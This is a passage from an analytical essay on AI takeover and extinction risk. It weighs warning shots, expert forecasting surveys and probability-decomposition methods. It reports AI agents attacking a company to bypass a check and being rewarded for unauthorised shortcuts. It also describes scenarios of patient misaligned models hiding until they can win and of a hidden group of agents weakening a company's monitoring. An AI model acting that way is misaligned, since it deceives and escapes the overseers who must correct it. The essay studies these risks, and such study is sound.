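The result is worrying for a government that relies on an AI's advice, because a patient adviser with an answer to everything could slowly change many minds. It doesn't show that an AI could talk a technician into helping with a crime. Moving someone a few points on a policy question is much easier than getting them to risk prison, and the experiments used only text. Participants also had no second AI to check the first one's claims, which is the protection Buterin proposes. If the advantage comes mostly from the volume of information, a loyal AI should be able to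 match it, but somebody would have to test that.

### Whether a warning would come, and whether it would help

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", meaning a failure serious enough to alert people but not so serious that they can't respond. If weak systems misbehave in public before strong ones can win, people get a chance to improve their defences. There was some response in 2026. OpenAI locked away the model that led the attack and delayed its largest training runs, and Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. The Medicare case has given the Australian government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

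Yudkowsky doubts that warnings usually produce strong defences. In the LessWrong discussion, he noted that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. These are fair examples of slow responses to danger, but they don't show that people would respond as slowly to an AI that had openly tried to seize power.

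A bigger problem is that the most dangerous systems might give no warning. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident may be the last clear warning shot. The agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, and she thinks they easily could have. She writes that, compared with AI systems' cheating six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

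Cotra's six-month forecast covers only an early step toward a takeover, in which agents become able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. One reader doubted that robot armies or nanotechnology would arrive that soon, but this step doesn't require them. The group could then draw in more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring while people went on supplying computers and handing over work. People would build everything the group needed in the open, so it wouldn't need a secret factory. Each step is possible, but Cotra's 50% estimate is an impression, not a measurement, and a plan of this kind would have to survive many more months of scrutiny than the July attack did.

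A misaligned system that understood its position would wait until it could win before misbehaving, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Warnings would then come mostly from reckless systems, and correcting those could make the rest look safer than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 models are misaligned, ten reckless and ten patient. If developers catch and remove the reckless ones, ten of the remaining 90 are still misaligned, and none of them will misbehave until it can win. Training could make this worse by teaching reckless models to be patient. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had already rewarded some agents for getting results by unauthorised means, so developers don't always know what they are teaching.

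But patience requires good judgement about when an attack would succeed, and the agents in July judged badly when they attacked a company to get past a check that didn't exist. A more capable system would make fewer such mistakes. While it waited, people could build the filters, sensors and secure software that Buterin describes, but they would have little reason to hurry if the AI behaved perfectly.

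## How likely and how soon: expert estimates

People need time to install filters, sensors and secure software. How much they have depends on three periods: the time until superintelligence arrives, the time from its arrival to a takeover, and the time from a takeover to the last human death. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about the first, but hardly anyone has estimated the other two.

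### When superintelligence might arrive

Most arrival forecasts are for AGI, which would probably come before superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

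The results are easy to misread because the question is about what the panel will say. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded an earlier result after criticism from titotal. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. That is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, since someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

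Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AGI much earlier than the panel does. In August 2026 their medians were 2030 and 2035, respectively. Some of the gap could come from definitions. The panel's definition requires AGI to be commercially available, but in *AI 2027* the AI gains its power from inside the company that built it. A takeover of that kind could happen before AGI had arrived by the panel's definition.

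AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, the researchers collectively gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the latest survey, from December 2024, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results.

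These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2098, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports another large effect of wording in the 2023 survey. Researchers asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance by particular years implied 34 years.

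Few surveys cover AI beyond human level. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about superintelligence. About 21% expected it in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25 years, while 6% thought it already existed. That 6% is only about six people, but their answer suggests that respondents understood the term differently.

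### From arrival to the last death

No major survey seems to have covered how long a takeover would take once superintelligence existed, or how long people would survive afterwards. The scenarios only assume a timeline, which ranges from about a week of preparation in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter to decades of waiting in IAI's essay.

An estimate of extinction by a given date is therefore a claim about all three periods. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

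The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would find it hard to agree with Hubinger. Its median answers imply roughly a 20% chance (0.80 × 0.25) of AGI by 2039, and less by 2036. Someone who accepted those dates would have to think AGI had a better than even chance of killing everyone within a few years of arriving to reach Hubinger's figure. Hubinger presumably expects powerful AI much sooner than the panel does. People can disagree greatly about the chance of extinction by 2036 while agreeing about how dangerous superintelligence would be once it existed.

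### What AI researchers were asked

Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, or 15% of those they contacted. They asked respondents one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What might cause this outcome | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
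| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Researchers also gave a higher probability to this outcome resulting from loss of control of AI than to it resulting from AI advances in general. This is contradictory, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to the outcome. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

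None of the three questions separates extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who expects a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of permanent disempowerment would answer 10%, and so would one who expects the reverse. If every such outcome began with a takeover, and a takeover had a 25% chance of ending in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, an answer of 10% would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction.

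AI Impacts published the successor to this survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few researchers moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question. In the new survey, 51% did across all three questions, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

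Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the new survey replied. It probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew participants from. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its questions, and thought attention to speculative dangers distracts from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different questions, including one about "extremely bad outcomes", produced similar medians. That is good evidence that small changes in wording don't matter much. But all four questions mentioned extinction, so they can't show what researchers would have said if the survey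 had framed the subject differently.

The way a survey presents the subject can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. Grace and colleagues doubt that such examples would change AI researchers' answers as much, because researchers are more used to probabilities and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers.

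Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same survey question. Kauk warns that the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. People who have read the same polls may echo them too.

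A more recent survey measures the likelihood of catastrophes that could be much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 specialists, nearly all with at least two years' work on AI risk. They answered anonymously in late 2025 and revised their answers after seeing one another's reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A million people are about 0.012% of humanity, and a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion.

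### Superforecasters and specialists

The clearest estimates of extinction alone come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over several months, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, which is close to the cautious threshold for a population that can recover.

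| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI specialists' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

IDM gives the tournament's estimate for extinction as about 3%, but that figure comes only from the specialists. The superforecasters thought extinction was about eight times less likely, and months of discussion did little to close the gap.

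A common argument for low estimates, which Vermeer's team also makes, was that killing nearly everyone is very difficult. But that argument explains only a small part of the disagreement. Dividing the second row of the table by the first gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to cause extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists. Both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, and they disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

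### Personal estimates in 2026

Public figures have given far higher numbers since then. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares several of them and notes that they rest on different assumptions. Others come from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and from Geoffrey Hinton's remarks to the BBC, reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

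| Person | Chance of extinction | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

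Williams's figure assumes that nobody regulates or slows AI, so it isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's, which is a seventh as high. If Williams thought there was an 80% chance that somebody would regulate or slow AI, and that extinction within three years would then be very unlikely, his overall estimate would be about 14%.

These people are also not a random sample. Palisade recruited them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety-team members are over-represented among those who agreed to speak. Researchers who think the risk is one in 10,000 have less reason to give such interviews. Axios lists an even wider range, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

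### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but the same groups have made other predictions about AI that can be checked, and many of those underestimated how fast it would improve. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

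The researchers in the 2023 survey estimated a 50% chance that a leading laboratory could build an AI within 22 years that proves theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Three years later, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. Mathematicians have yet to judge how many meet that standard, but 22 years already looks far too long.

The 2026 panel may have made the same mistake. It predicted the length of the longest software tasks that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

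These errors are a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's estimate of 2050, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. Faster progress leaves less time to build defences, which should raise anyone's estimate of the risk somewhat. However, if a superforecaster gave 0.38% because isolated people are hard to kill, an AI's skill at mathematics is not evidence against that reasoning.

### Multiplying premises

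Some researchers divide the question into steps instead of asking for a single number. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 from six claims, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have powerful reasons to use it | 80% |
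| AI that never seeks power is much harder to make than AI that sometimes does but still looks useful | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over a trillion dollars of harm | 65% |
| Almost everyone permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The last claim is mostly a value judgement about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power permanently, and the calculation has no step for extinction. If we replace that claim with Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone, the original 5% falls to about 1.4%.

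### Multiplying failed protections

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, AI might still have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these protections would be enough, so the authors calculate the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

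The two methods give the same answer if the premises are simply the failures of the protections. Suppose there is an 80% chance that technical barriers don't stop AI, a 90% chance that no ban does, a 40% chance that the AI then has dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that people fail to stop it. Carlsmith's method multiplies these four premises:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 14.4%

On the survival-stories method, the four protections have a 20%, 10%, 60% and 50% chance of working. Their chances of failing are therefore the same four numbers, 80%, 90%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to the same 14.4%.

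The choice of method affects what people consider when they estimate the risk. Readers of an argument for doom look for weak premises, while readers of a survival story look for ways it could go wrong. Cappelen and his co-authors think their method makes sceptics explain how humanity would survive. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't tell us how reliable the protections are. The chance of doom is 0.01% if each of the four protections has a 90% chance of working, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

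They also define doom more broadly than extinction, including a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They consider a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stops at 2070. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4% by 2070 but about 86% over 2,000 years. They argue that small risks will keep accumulating because developers will always be tempted to trade some safety for more power. If people eventually made AI permanently safe, the yearly risk would fall and the total would stop growing.

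### Dependence and other routes

In the example above, the 50% chance that people fail to stop a dangerous AI should apply only to cases where the AI has dangerous goals. If someone arrived at 50% by thinking about AI systems in general, the right figure might be 80%, because a misaligned AI would try to hide. That would raise the result from 14.4% to about 23%. Dependence can also lower the result. If early AI systems misbehaved so openly that the chance of having no effective ban fell from 90% to 60%, the result would be 9.6%.

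A single chain can also miss some of the ways people could lose everything. In the gradual scenarios, companies and governments may use AI to displace people, and even perfectly obedient AI would not prevent this. If this route has an independent 5% chance of leading to the same outcome, the total is 1 − (0.856 × 0.95), or about 18.7%. Critics of a long chain of premises often point out how small the product is, but they also need to check which routes the chain leaves out.

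*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) was an early formal attempt to represent both chains of events and alternative routes to catastrophe. Its model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a nuclear power station could fail. The catastrophe is at the top, and the events that could combine to cause it are beneath. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

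In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, a catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself, somebody must build such an AI, and people must fail both to contain it and to give it safe goals. The AI must also fail to adopt safe goals by itself, and there must be nothing to deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Barrett and Baum don't count the loss of control as a catastrophe in itself, whereas Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment is one.

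They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain. They were also unsure about parts of the model's structure. For example, they listed four kinds of measure that developers could build into an AI to keep its goals safe, including stable goals and openness to correction, but marked the gate above them "AND/OR?". This leaves open whether safety fails only when all four measures fail or when any one of them does.

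Suppose each of the four safety measures has an independent 30% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, the chance of unsafe goals is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If all four have to work, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely should estimate about 38%. Two people could therefore agree on how reliable every measure is and still reach opposite conclusions, and a survey that collected only their final estimates would not show why.

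### What the numbers can support

Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a track record the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain has done so on hundreds of other days, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Extinction estimates have no such record, and no decisive test is available in advance. They show what informed people believe and how far they disagree, but they can't support a precise calculation of costs and benefits. With 8.2 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to about 31 million expected deaths and the specialists' 3% to about 246 million. If a policy makes sense at both figures, we don't need to settle which group is right. But if asking the question differently could have produced an answer a thousand times lower, we shouldn't rely much on the 31 million figure by itself.

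An estimate with separate steps is more useful than a single number because readers can see which step they disagree with and replace it. For example, Carlsmith gives a 40% chance of permanent disempowerment in his fifth step. Someone who puts that chance at 10% but accepts his other estimates gets a total of about 1.3% instead of 5%.

Surveys could do the same by asking each person for the chance of a takeover by a given date, the chance that a takeover would kill everyone, and how long that would take. They could ask separately about disempowerment without deaths. The answers would still be guesses, but a reader could tell whether a researcher who said 10% meant the chance that people would die or only that they would lose power.
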